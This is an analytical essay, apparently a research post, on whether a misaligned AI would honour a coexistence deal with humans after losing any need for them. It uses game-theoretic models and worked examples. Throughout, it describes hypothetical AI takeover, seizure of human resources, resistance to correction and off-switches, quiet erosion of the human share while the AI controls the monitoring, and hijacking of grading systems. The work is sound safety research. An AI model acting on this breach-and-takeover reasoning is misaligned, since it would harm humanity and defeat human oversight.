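# Would a misaligned AI keep a coexistence deal once humans have no leverage left?

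## The deal, and what changes when human leverage ends

An AI system is misaligned when it reliably pursues goals that its makers and the rest of humanity do not share. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train a modern AI on rewards instead of writing its goals down as instructions. The system picks up whatever goals happened to earn the reward, and these may differ from the ones the developers had in mind. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the standard reason to expect conflict even if the AI's goals are not hostile: almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and humans hold some of those resources. Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to bring it about, and the argument does not depend on whether the AI has experiences.

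In a coexistence deal, a misaligned AI agrees to leave humans a stated share of resources and freedom, and humans give something up in return. They might stop trying to switch the AI off or retrain it, let it run its own power stations and factories, or agree not to build a second AI of comparable strength. The AI's side is simpler to write down but takes much longer to perform, because it has to leave humans their share every year from then on.

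At first, the AI keeps the deal because humans have leverage. They can withhold things from it, or act against it, if it breaks the deal. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expects both kinds of leverage to fade as AI grows more capable. If the AI can already mine, build and repair for itself, withholding no longer works, but humans may still have one thing to threaten it with.

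### The rival threat

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that if humanity had just built one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything), it could build a second if left alone. Humans by themselves might stand no chance against the first AI, but the second might be a real threat to it. The second AI would not have to be friendly to humans to pose that threat; it would only have to want the same energy and matter as the first.

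Soares offered this as a reason for an AI to kill people early, since doing so looks easier than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever humans build next. But if an attack would be risky or take a lot of resources at the time, the AI might instead make concessions to remove the danger. Humans could therefore bargain by offering to give up their ability to build the rival.

Commenters under the post thought the danger from humans was small. One estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend far less than a trillionth of its resources and cut the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another pointed out that several AI guards for every living person would need little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. Both estimates assume an AI that has already spread and built up its industry. An AI in its first months, with a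 few data centres and no guards, would presumably offer humans a good deal more. The threat of a rival therefore gives humans less leverage over time. As humans become easier to police, the AI has less reason to kill them, but also less reason to give them anything.

The threat can disappear in several ways, which probably overlap. The most direct is the deal itself. If the AI is compensating humans for giving up building rivals, humans keep their side by closing the laboratories and dismantling the plants that make advanced chips. Rebuilding a chip industry from nothing would take years, and the AI would have every reason to watch for it.

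The loss of skills would be harder to notice. People learn to train leading AI models by doing it, so a generation after the last laboratory closes, there may be textbooks but nobody who has done the work. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think it plausible that the first AI of human-level generality would crowd out investment in others. If so, companies might stop building them for commercial reasons, even without a treaty.

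Another route is the AI's own growth. Goldstein lists three things that drive it: more data and computing power bring fairly predictable gains, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems. Humans could honour every clause of the deal and keep a hidden laboratory as insurance, but a rival AI built there would start years behind one that had been improving the whole time, and could be too weak to matter. This is the hardest of the three routes to block because it needs no concession from anyone.

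### The commitment problem

Political scientists know this situation from the study of war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of the answer is the commitment problem: a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. The following numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Fearon's.

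Suppose humans and an AI have resources worth 100 to divide in one period and 1,000 in the next, which represents the long future. During the first period, humans can still build a rival, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning a fight. The winner would take everything from then on, but the fighting would destroy a fifth of it. Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440 to each side. Splitting the resources equally in both periods is worth 550 to each, so both sides prefer the deal.

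By the second period, the rival threat is gone and the humans' chance of winning a fight has dropped to 5%. Fighting is now worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 to them. The AI promised them 500, but it can give them 40 instead, and they gain nothing by refusing.

In the first period, the humans can see this coming. Even if the AI gives them the entire 100 at once, peace brings them only 140 in total, while fighting immediately brings 440. So they fight, even though both sides would have preferred a bargain. If the humans' chance of winning had fallen only to 45%, peace with the same upfront transfer would have been worth 100 + 360 = 460 to them, and the deal would have held.

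Powell (2006) turned this into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after subtracting what each side could get by force. In the example, the AI can expect to get 440 by force in the first period and 0.95 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 760 in the second, a rise of 320. The surplus is only 1,100 − 880 = 220, so no promise can make up for the shift.

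In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the problem comes entirely from the incentives the stronger party will have later. An AI could sign the deal sincerely, and humans could have tools good enough to confirm its sincerity, but the payoffs in the second period would be the same.

Repetition doesn't help much either. In many dealings, people behave well today because a cheated partner will retaliate tomorrow. Fearon's counterexample is a pair of gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to share the town, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation for protection, because the victim would be dead. Humans would likewise be unable to retaliate against an AI that broke a coexistence deal thoroughly enough.

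The human side of the deal makes matters worse, because what humans hand over is also what protected them. Fearon discusses the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin seems to have thought some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because the Finns did not trust him not to use the gain to press for more. War followed, though both governments had clearly wished to avoid it. Goldstein sees the same structure in any negotiation over an AI's off-switch. Humans could try giving up their capacity in small steps, one chip plant at a time, with payment at each step, and Fearon does find that finely divisible territory removes the reason for war. But this does not protect the smaller party's share. If the terms follow the balance of power at every step, that share keeps shrinking as the party loses power.

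Fearon and Powell were explaining why a declining power attacks while it still can. Here, humans have taken the deal instead, the second period has arrived, and their chance of winning a fight is now nearer zero than 5%. If the AI still hands over the promised 500, it must have a reason other than human strength. Fearon's article hints at two possible reasons. An effective sheriff would keep the gunslingers safe from each other, and a rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as Europe's great powers did when they let their neighbours make compensating gains.

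### Where the existing proposals stop

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, one of the best-known proposals for deals with AIs, is limited to misaligned AIs that work strategically against their overseers but arrive too early to win. An AI counts as early if it has at most about a 1% chance of coming out of the period of fastest AI progress with significant control over the future. Under the deal, the AI would admit its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and report the security holes it knows about. In exchange, humans would put money into a foundation that would serve the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay locked up until people had better tools for finding out whether the AI had cooperated.

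Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrustworthy AIs safely, grants that commitment problems affect the AI's promises as well as the human ones. It is optimistic because the deal gives the AI "equity in a future where humans are in control". That is a good reason for optimism about an early AI, which gets its share only if humans stay in charge. The reason no longer applies once humans lose control, because an AI that can take the whole future has no use for a small share of it. Redwood expects powerful AIs that always value more resources to ignore the offer and try to take over, although it thinks some of its points also apply to later AIs whose wants are easier to satisfy. The title of a later post, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, also specifies early AIs.

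Salib and Goldstein consider more powerful AIs. They would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs could make billions of small trades worth more in total than anything a war could bring. They reject a single grand pact in which each side promises not to destroy the other. Such a pact closely resembles a coexistence deal, and they note that no court could enforce it because no one would be left to sue after a breach.

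Salib and Goldstein's argument covers AIs of "moderate power", which they define broadly. An AI falls outside that range only if it could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and too fast for people even to destroy their own resources out of spite, or if it has no task left that it would rather give to a human than do itself. The breadth of this range is a good reason not to assume that human leverage will end soon. But Salib and Goldstein offer no mechanism for securing cooperation from AIs outside it, which need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. If the first candidates for rights are of that kind, they write, "We are dead either way." They also concede that trade could make a moderately powerful AI rich enough to join the stronger group, and that it would then lose its reasons to cooperate.

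The wider debate has the same limit. Goldstein's own paper on war excludes AIs dramatically stronger than humans, on the grounds that models of conflict can't help us understand people stepping on ant-hills. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a survey of the field in the news outlet Transformer, describes the likely partner as an AI that could try to seize power but isn't sure it would succeed. Each of these schemes depends on humans still having some ability to reward or hurt the AI, so none can simply be extended past the point where that ability ends.

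### Seeing a breach, punishing it, wanting it

Discussions of whether an AI would keep its word tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone would notice a breach, whether anyone would punish it, and whether the AI would want to commit one.

Transformer remarks that an AI's promise not to kill us seems impossible to verify. That is right in the sense that nobody can confirm today that the AI will keep its promise forever. A breach would be obvious, but nobody would be able to punish it. The AI could also reduce the human share gradually, by a fraction of a percent a year, while running the instruments that measure it. A guarantor able to retaliate might then never learn that it had cause. Better monitoring would help with this gradual reduction, but it wouldn't help with an open attack.

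Whether the AI would want to break the deal depends on how much keeping it would set back the AI's own goals. If the human share is tiny compared with what the AI controls, that loss may be small, and even a weak preference for leaving people alone could outweigh it. An AI might also keep promises because it is in its character to do so, though sceptics doubt that a misaligned one would.

A mechanism passes the compliance test if the AI's expected penalty for breaking the deal is at least as large as what it gives up by keeping the deal. The expected penalty is the loss the AI would suffer if punished, multiplied by the chance of punishment. Suppose a breach has a 90% chance of being detected, and a detected breach has a 10% chance of being punished. The chance of punishment is then 9%, so the loss would have to be at least about eleven times what the AI gives up by keeping the deal. If no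 one can punish the AI, the expected penalty is zero, however good the monitoring is.

Five mechanisms might supply a penalty after human leverage has gone:

- Reputation would hold the AI to the deal if other parties it hopes to deal with, known or merely suspected, would treat it worse after a breach.
- A dead-man switch does damage automatically unless someone keeps signalling that all is well, so it can punish a breach that leaves no human able to act.
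- Escrow puts something valuable to the AI, such as a capability it lacks, in the hands of a custodian who releases it only while the AI keeps the terms.
- A guarantor is a third party, in this case another AI, that undertakes to punish whoever breaks the deal.
- A commitment device is anything the AI does now that removes or penalises its later option to break its word; Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of an AI that hands future decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

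## Work out what the AI gains by breaking the deal

Let *c* be what keeping the deal costs the AI, *L* its loss if someone punishes a breach, and *q* the chance of punishment, with both amounts measured in yearly output. "Output" here means progress on whatever the AI is after, which could be scientific discoveries or paperclips. In symbols, the compliance test is

*qL* ≥ *c*.

Most arguments about enforcement concern the left-hand side. The right-hand side, what the AI gains by breaking the deal, matters just as much. It changes as the AI grows, because the AI can give up more or less by leaving humans the same share.

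### Mohseni's model

Mohseni asks when a peaceful agreement with a far more capable AI leaves humans at least as well off as they were before AI existed. The model has one unit of resources to divide, and five quantities do most of the work:

- *x* is the human share of the resources. The AI gets the rest, 1 − *x*.
- *κ* (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning how much output it gets from each unit of resources.
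- *θ* (theta) is its independence from humans, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human labour and institutions. At *θ* = 1 it needs nobody.
- *γ* (gamma) is the damage humans can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
- *α* (alpha) is the AI's degree of care, the weight it puts on human wellbeing as against its own output. At *α* = 0 it gives humans something only when that pays.

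Humans don't need all the resources back to be as well off as before, because AI technology makes resources more productive for them too. Mohseni calls the share they need *x*ₕ. If AI makes resources three times as productive for humans, *x*ₕ is one third.

Now take an AI without care. If it keeps the peace and leaves humans a share *x*, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). If relations break down, it loses whatever humans contributed and suffers the damage they can do, which leaves it with *κ*(*θ* − *γ*). It prefers peace when the first amount is larger, and that is the case when *x* is below 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Humans need more than *x*ₕ. A share that satisfies both sides can therefore exist only if

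*x*ₕ < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

This is part (ii) of Mohseni's first theorem. The right-hand side adds what humans can withhold (1 − *θ*) to what they can destroy (*γ*), the two kinds of human leverage. For a fully independent AI, 1 − *θ* is zero and the condition becomes *x*ₕ < *γ*, so the damage humans can do, as a fraction of the AI's output, has to exceed the share they need.

Multiplying both sides of that last condition by *κ* gives the compliance test for certain punishment. The AI gives up *κx*ₕ by keeping the deal, and the penalty for breaking it is *κγ*. The same comparison works for any other share the two sides could agree on. If punishment is uncertain, *γ* must be multiplied by *q*.

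Humans may not get an acceptable share even when one exists. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters for an AI that humans could not damage. In 62.3% of them, some share would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining with a careless AI produced such a share in only 36.8%. In the other cases where one existed, the AI's bargaining power was strong enough to push humans below their old level. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. A coexistence deal might avoid this problem if humans settle the terms while they are still strong. The AI will then keep to those terms for as long as they pass the test.

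### The same threat against a larger AI

Because *γ* is a fraction, it falls as the AI's total output rises if humans can destroy a fixed amount of the AI's capacity, and it approaches zero if the AI keeps growing. Mohseni assumes this without proving it. The assumption would be wrong if the possible damage grew in step with the AI's economy, for instance because every new factory depended on one vulnerable component. But an AI that expected trouble would have good reason to avoid building its factories that way.

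Suppose an AI produces 100 units a year and has promised humans 1% of that. If it breaks the deal, humans are certain to destroy capacity worth 5 units a year, which the AI can't replace. The AI gives up 1 unit a year by keeping the deal and would lose 5 by breaking it, so it keeps the deal. If the AI grows to 1,000 units a year, the human share rises to 10 while the damage stays at 5, so the AI does better by breaking the deal. The threat of damage stops deterring a breach once output passes 500 units a year, because the human share is then more than 5.

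Suppose instead that the deal had promised humans 1 unit a year, whatever the AI's output.

| AI's yearly output | Damage humans can do | Cost of a 1% share | Cost of a fixed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 1 |

The damage from breaking the deal is at least as large as the fixed claim, however large the AI grows. So a deal that has to survive the AI's growth should promise humans a fixed amount rather than a percentage, unless the penalty grows too. In exchange for this security, humans give up any share in the growth, and by the last row they hold 0.01% of what the AI produces.

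In Mohseni's model, promising humans a particular continent amounts to promising them a fixed share of resources rather than a fixed amount, because the total stock never changes and the AI grows by getting more out of each unit. The AI therefore gives up more by keeping the promise as *κ* rises. The sacrifice would stay small only if the AI grew by spreading to new places, such as other planets. A better promise would define the humans' claim in terms of the resource they could destroy. If humans are owed one gigawatt of power and could destroy five, the comparison remains one against five however much the AI learns to make from a gigawatt.

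The example assumes that punishment is certain and that the AI can't rebuild, and both assumptions favour the deal. With a claim of 1 unit a year and damage of 5 units a year, the deal holds only while the chance of punishment is at least 20%, and a fixed claim doesn't stop the AI from improving its defences. The damage also has to last, because a breach saves the AI the human share every year from then on. If the AI values each year's output at 99% of the year before, a permanent saving of 1 unit a year is worth 100 units to it today. If it could repair the lost capacity in three years, it would lose only about 15 units, and even the fixed claim would fail.

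### How much care would replace the threat

If an AI places some value on people doing well, it gains less by breaking the deal, because the share it leaves them already gives it something it values.

Mohseni works out how much care is necessary once leverage has gone completely, with *θ* = 1 and *γ* = 0. Leaving humans the share *x*ₕ costs the AI *κx*ₕ of output. What it gets in return is human wellbeing at the pre-AI level, which the model sets at about 0.63. The AI weighs its own output by 1 − *α* and human wellbeing by *α*, so it comes out ahead only if

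*α* > *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + 0.63).

With *x*ₕ at one third, the required care is 0.35 when capability is 1, 0.98 when it is 100, and 0.998 when it is 1,000. The individual figures mean little, because they depend on the units for output and wellbeing. But in any fixed units, the required care gets closer to perfect as the AI becomes more capable.

That result rests on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans at the share they need. Among the parameter combinations where the AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could hurt humans badly, the median requirement was 0.984 with the premise and 0.511 without it.

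Mohseni treats care as the replacement for leverage, but the two can also work together. In the running example, an AI producing 1,000 units a year gives humans 1%, or 10 units, and would lose 5 units to damage if it broke the deal. It would still keep the deal if it valued the humans' wellbeing as much as the remaining 5 units.

### Humans as a small expense

A common reply is that keeping humans alive will eventually take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Earth needs very little energy compared with what an AI using the whole Sun would have.

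In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount is tiny. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that leaves a gap in its solar collectors to let light reach Earth has slightly less energy for everything else, so it needs a reason to leave one.

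Yudkowsky is right that the AI gains by breaking the deal if the expected penalty is exactly zero, because any gain then exceeds the penalty. But an expected penalty of one billionth of the AI's output would outweigh what it gains by taking Earth's sunlight. Enforcement that looks hopelessly weak could therefore work if the AI's output is large enough and the human claim stays fixed.

Slight care for humans might have the same effect. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives essentially the same condition as the model: the AI's industrial expansion would kill people by default if sparing them required more than the AI was motivated to give up. The dispute is over how strong a slight motive would be. In a LessWrong exchange under the heading *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, one participant separates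 two things that people call caring a little. An AI might prefer a world with living humans to one without, all else equal, but still prefer an extra galaxy to either. Or it might be willing to give up a small amount of what it wants so that humans survive. Only the second kind of caring reduces what the AI loses by keeping the deal enough to matter, and the first is easy to mistake for it because the AI would describe both in the same words.

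Mohseni agrees that growth makes humans easier to satisfy. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable, the required care stops rising. When the two quantities are equal, it levels off at about 0.73 for an AI with overwhelming bargaining power. Mohseni doubts that productivity can keep pace for long, since people need land, food and energy, and technology reduces those needs only up to a point.

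Early on, those needs are large. Farming uses about a third of the world's land. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at around 1,300 per square kilometre, housing eight billion people would take 4% to 5% of the world's land, not counting farmland. Losing that land would matter to an AI whose industry is still confined to Earth, especially if it wants to expand quickly, because an early delay postpones everything that follows.

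As a rough illustration, suppose humans need one third of the AI's resources and can do damage equal to 5% of its output. The threat of damage alone is far too small to make the deal worth keeping. If the AI also relies on humans for 30% of its production, their combined leverage is 35%, and a deal is just possible. Humans need the largest share of resources at a time when they probably have something besides the threat of damage to bargain with. Much later, they may need only a billionth. The dangerous period is in between, when the AI no longer needs human workers but still gets nearly all its materials from Earth.

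### Goals that stop at enough

A goal is satiable if, beyond some amount of resources, more adds little or nothing. An AI with satiable goals could reach that amount and have little or no use for the human share.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably not." People want only so much oxygen, but they want other things without limit. Training is likely to give an AI a messy collection of goals, and one open-ended goal among them is enough to keep it wanting more. Even a simple goal can absorb endless resources. An AI that wanted only for a particular car to be painted red could keep checking that the car was red and build defences against anyone who might repaint it.

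Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI may not stay lazy, since it might build a tireless successor if that is the easiest way to get its modest task done. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same supplement, argues that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable pattern for a planner than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". Both arguments rest on how planning works in general, and nobody has tested them on an AI of the relevant kind.

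They also show less than Mohseni's premise requires. The car example shows that the AI would always prefer a little more. Mohseni's premise is that as the AI's capability grows, each extra unit becomes *more* valuable to it, relative to what the unit is worth to humans. An AI could always prefer a little more without meeting that premise. It would still have some use for the human share, but so little that a small penalty would outweigh it.

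*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to have roughly this attitude to resources. The recommended utility function is *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*aw*), where *w* is the AI's wealth and *a* sets how quickly additional wealth loses its value. Such an AI prefers a small, likely payment to a gamble on a much larger one. In one of the paper's examples, the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of receiving what humans promise it, and a promise of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. The scheme works only if payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that it would fail with AIs that are nearly certain to win.

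After human leverage has ended, the AI is nearly certain to win, so small payments no longer help. The same attitude to risk could still help, because it makes the AI give more weight to unlikely penalties. In the earlier example, with a fixed claim of 1 unit and a possible loss of 5, an AI that simply maximises expected output keeps the deal if the chance of punishment is at least 20%. With the utility function above, and *a* set at 1 per unit of yearly output, a chance of 1.2% is enough. That threshold stays the same however rich the AI becomes, because with this function its wealth doesn't affect how it judges a given gamble. The attitude doesn't help if the deal is badly worded. If the AI would give up 10 units by handing over the share but lose at most 5 as punishment, it comes out ahead by breaking the deal even if it is punished, so no chance of punishment is high enough.

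Some AI preferences may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants high scores from whatever system grades its work. Developers could award the scores as long as they didn't catch it misbehaving. If it had no more ambitious goals, it would have little reason to seize control unless it was more confident of succeeding than of continuing to get its scores. The evidence about what present models want is thin, however. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when offered this deal, mostly denied having preferences of its own. Redwood also says that satisfying such preferences stops being a solution once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. If an AI that powerful wants high scores, it can take over the grading system and guard it against interference, including from the humans who used to award the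 scores.

### An AI that needs nothing from humans

The most hopeful objection is that humans' loss of leverage isn't bad news. Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as humans lose influence, they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so nobody needs to fight them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to do so.

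A formal model partly supports Barnett. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a steady reward and faces some risk of being switched off in each period. Attacking humans removes that risk, but the AI loses a fixed amount of reward once. If the risk is 1% per period and the AI values reward in each period at 99% of reward in the one before, it does better by attacking whenever it would lose less than about 49 periods' reward. If the risk is zero, as it would be once humans can no longer threaten the AI, it never does better by attacking, because it would lose reward without reducing any risk.

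In Saklakov's model, though, the AI gains nothing by breaking the deal because humans have no resources it could take. Barnett's analogy also leaves out resources worth taking. Farmers and settlers took land from hunter-gatherers who posed no threat to them, because they wanted the land. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point with chimpanzees. Many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm, but both species are endangered because people also want timber and land. Plenty of space elsewhere hasn't protected the forests, since people can use both.

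Barnett anticipates a comparison with wild animals and gives three reasons why humans would fare better. The first is that humans can negotiate and make agreements. That explains how there could be a deal, but not why an AI would keep it. The second is that AIs may develop norms against harming the less capable, since each of them might one day be the weaker party. This depends on how other AIs would respond to a breach. The third is that humans may enhance their own abilities enough to stay relevant. That would give humans some leverage back, if they could keep up.

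The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in the same discussion, expects bargaining to work against humans. AIs that don't care about people could all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. Humans might pay them not to, but each year the AIs would lose less in a war and humans would have less to offer. In the end, Byrnes writes, humans are offered a painless death in return for not resisting. In Mohseni's inequality, too, the largest share that an AI would concede rather than fight over approaches zero as *γ* does, if the AI neither cares about humans nor depends on them.

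Barnett and Byrnes therefore differ mainly on whether the AI will want what humans have. Mohseni concedes that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching human resources, humans keep what they had. But it could leave them worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Barnett thinks even a disappointing future would probably include a comfortable retirement for humans, because AIs would create so much wealth. Mohseni's model doesn't guarantee this, because bargaining protects only what humans could keep if talks failed, which can be less than they had before AI.

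Barnett has a strong case on one point. Once humans can't build a rival, the AI loses the motive Soares described for killing them, leaving only competition over resources. That motive is weaker, and a well-worded claim can weaken it further.

How much the AI gains by breaking the deal, though, depends on what the deal gives people. Mohseni accepts that an AI with bounded goals would give up little to satisfy people who want only consumption, such as the use of their farmland, but shows that this isn't true if people also want to be able to correct the AI. Each correction might stop the AI from reaching its goal, and a working off-switch could stop it from getting anything it wants. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI must care about people to tolerate it.

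## Check whether reputation with known parties would hold the AI

People keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they expect to deal with the same partner again. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains once and loses that customer's business from then on. Game theorists call the simplest version of this a grim trigger, in which each side cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again after that. The threat works if the lost future business is worth more than the gain from cheating.

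Reputation also works only if neither side knows which meeting will be the last. If both know there will be ten, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Each then expects to be cheated in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, so nothing restrains them in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

Once the AI knows it needs nothing more from humans, it has as little reason to protect its reputation with them as it would at a last meeting, however long the two share the planet. Unlike the loser in Fearon's gunfight, humans might survive a breach and refuse all further dealings, but the AI would be no worse off. Reputation can therefore hold the AI to a coexistence deal only while it still values cooperation from humans or from somebody else.

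### Thompson's three cases

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a misaligned superintelligence would usually not take everything. In his example, the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. If a government can punish theft and would rather punish it than tolerate it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the government and considers three situations.

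In the first, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People can't fight the local AI, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything drives them away permanently, so it may do better by taking less.

The second has a single AI and nowhere to flee. Here Thompson borrows an argument that the economist Mancur Olson made about dictators: a ruler who expects to stay in power taxes people instead of looting them, because people who lose everything stop producing more than they need. Both situations lead to the same condition. Let

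- *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it seizes everything,
- *T* be what it gets every year if it holds back,
- *s* be what it gets in each year after a seizure,
- *δ* (delta) be its discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit of output a year from now.

Holding back forever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Seizing everything is worth *S* now plus *s* in each later year. The AI holds back if

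*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*),

and multiplying through by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Suppose seizing everything gives the AI 100 at once and 5 a year afterwards, while restraint gives it 20 a year. Restraint is then worth at least as much as seizure only if the AI's discount factor is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values restraint at 200 and seizure at 145, so it holds back. At 0.8, the values are 100 and 120, so it seizes everything.

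The compliance test applies here too. The AI with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up 80 in the first year by holding back. If it breached the deal, it would lose 15 in every later year, which is worth 135 to it today. Nobody has to detect the breach or decide to punish it, because the penalty is the output that people no longer produce.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up, and he warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire. But a long life doesn't make an AI patient about resources it can invest. If its industry grows by 20% a year, one unit next year is worth 1/1.2 of a unit now, or about 0.83. That is just below the threshold in the example, so the AI might loot even if it expected to live forever.

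Restraint in this model also falls well short of keeping a coexistence deal. The AI never pays for zinc in either situation, because taking some for free is always better. It leaves people just enough to keep them working. Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat and says the same logic would guide a slave-owner. If the deal had promised humans half of everything, the AI would instead leave them whatever share kept production highest for its own purposes.

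### When human output loses its value

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI finds better ways to produce what people produce. In the table, the land, metals and power stations that the AI could seize from humans are still worth 100, but human output becomes less useful to it. The yearly gain after a seizure stays at a quarter of the gain from restraint.

| Yearly gain from restraint | Yearly gain after seizure | Lowest discount factor at which the AI holds back |
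|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.992 |
| 0 | 0 | none is high enough |

Even an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 seizes everything once restraint brings it less than about 1.3 a year.

The table favors the deal, because it assumes that the AI does nothing with what it seizes. If the AI put its own machines on the land and they produced 20 a year, it would lose nothing in later years by driving people out, so no discount factor below 1 would be high enough to make it keep the deal. If the machines produced 30 a year, the further ahead the AI looked, the more it would gain from replacing people.

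Thompson replies by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some of the work to others. The AI might be the best zinc miner and still prefer to use its computing power on interstellar engineering. This argument works if the AI's capacity is scarce and using people takes fewer resources than any other alternative. But an AI that can build simple mining machines needn't use much of its capacity on zinc, and people need land, food and energy while they work. Once a machine can produce more zinc from the same resources, the AI gains by replacing the people.

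Thompson's third situation, trade on credit, looks bleaker but depends less on a shared future. The AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs have claims on the same people. Humans respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to produce it. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

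The AI keeps the deal if its discount factor over the waiting period is at least *I*/*E*. Here *E* is what it gains from the trade, and *I* is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, a discount factor of 0.6 is enough. As the AI becomes more self-sufficient, *I* rises, and when it reaches 10 the trade stops.

People living at subsistence might accept being ignored, but Thompson assumes they have nothing worth taking. He writes, "An ASI cannot steal that which does not yet exist," which is true of refined zinc that nobody has made. However, the ore under their land and the land they farm already exist, and an AI that wants them has no reason to pay in advance.

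Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do harm as a side effect, for instance by polluting, and that humans could pay it to do less harm. It's hard to see what humans would pay with if the AI doesn't need anything they make. The AI would also have no more reason to keep this second bargain than it had to keep the first.

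### Merchants who could leave together

If humans can't punish a breach by withdrawing, other parties might do so for them. Medieval merchants found a way for many weak parties to gain leverage together. A ruler could promise foreign traders safety and rob them once they arrived, and few traders could expect military help from home. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds arose to solve this problem.

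A trader who had been robbed could refuse to come back, but in a busy port one trader's future taxes were worth almost nothing to the ruler. The ruler lost much more if all the traders left together. A later chapter on the same theory, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, describes how German merchants in Bruges learned to do this. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg. Bruges negotiated for two years and promised better treatment. It then respected the rights of the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but went back to abusing the Germans. The German office in Bruges had no authority over merchants elsewhere, so the city didn't take its threats seriously.

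The German towns became better organised after that. When Bremen's merchants refused to join an embargo against Norway in 1284, the other towns shut them out of every German trading office abroad. In 1307 the Germans left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, and stayed away until 1309. Bruges then kept its agreements, and trade in Flanders flourished for about fifty years. During another embargo, in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break it. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms two years later.

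Economists disagree about how much control a guild needed over its members. As traders leave during an embargo, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler, so he has reason to treat them well. Greif and his co-authors conclude that guilds had to punish members who broke an embargo. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reply that a guild only had to be able to limit its membership. In both accounts, the merchants as a group had something the ruler wanted.

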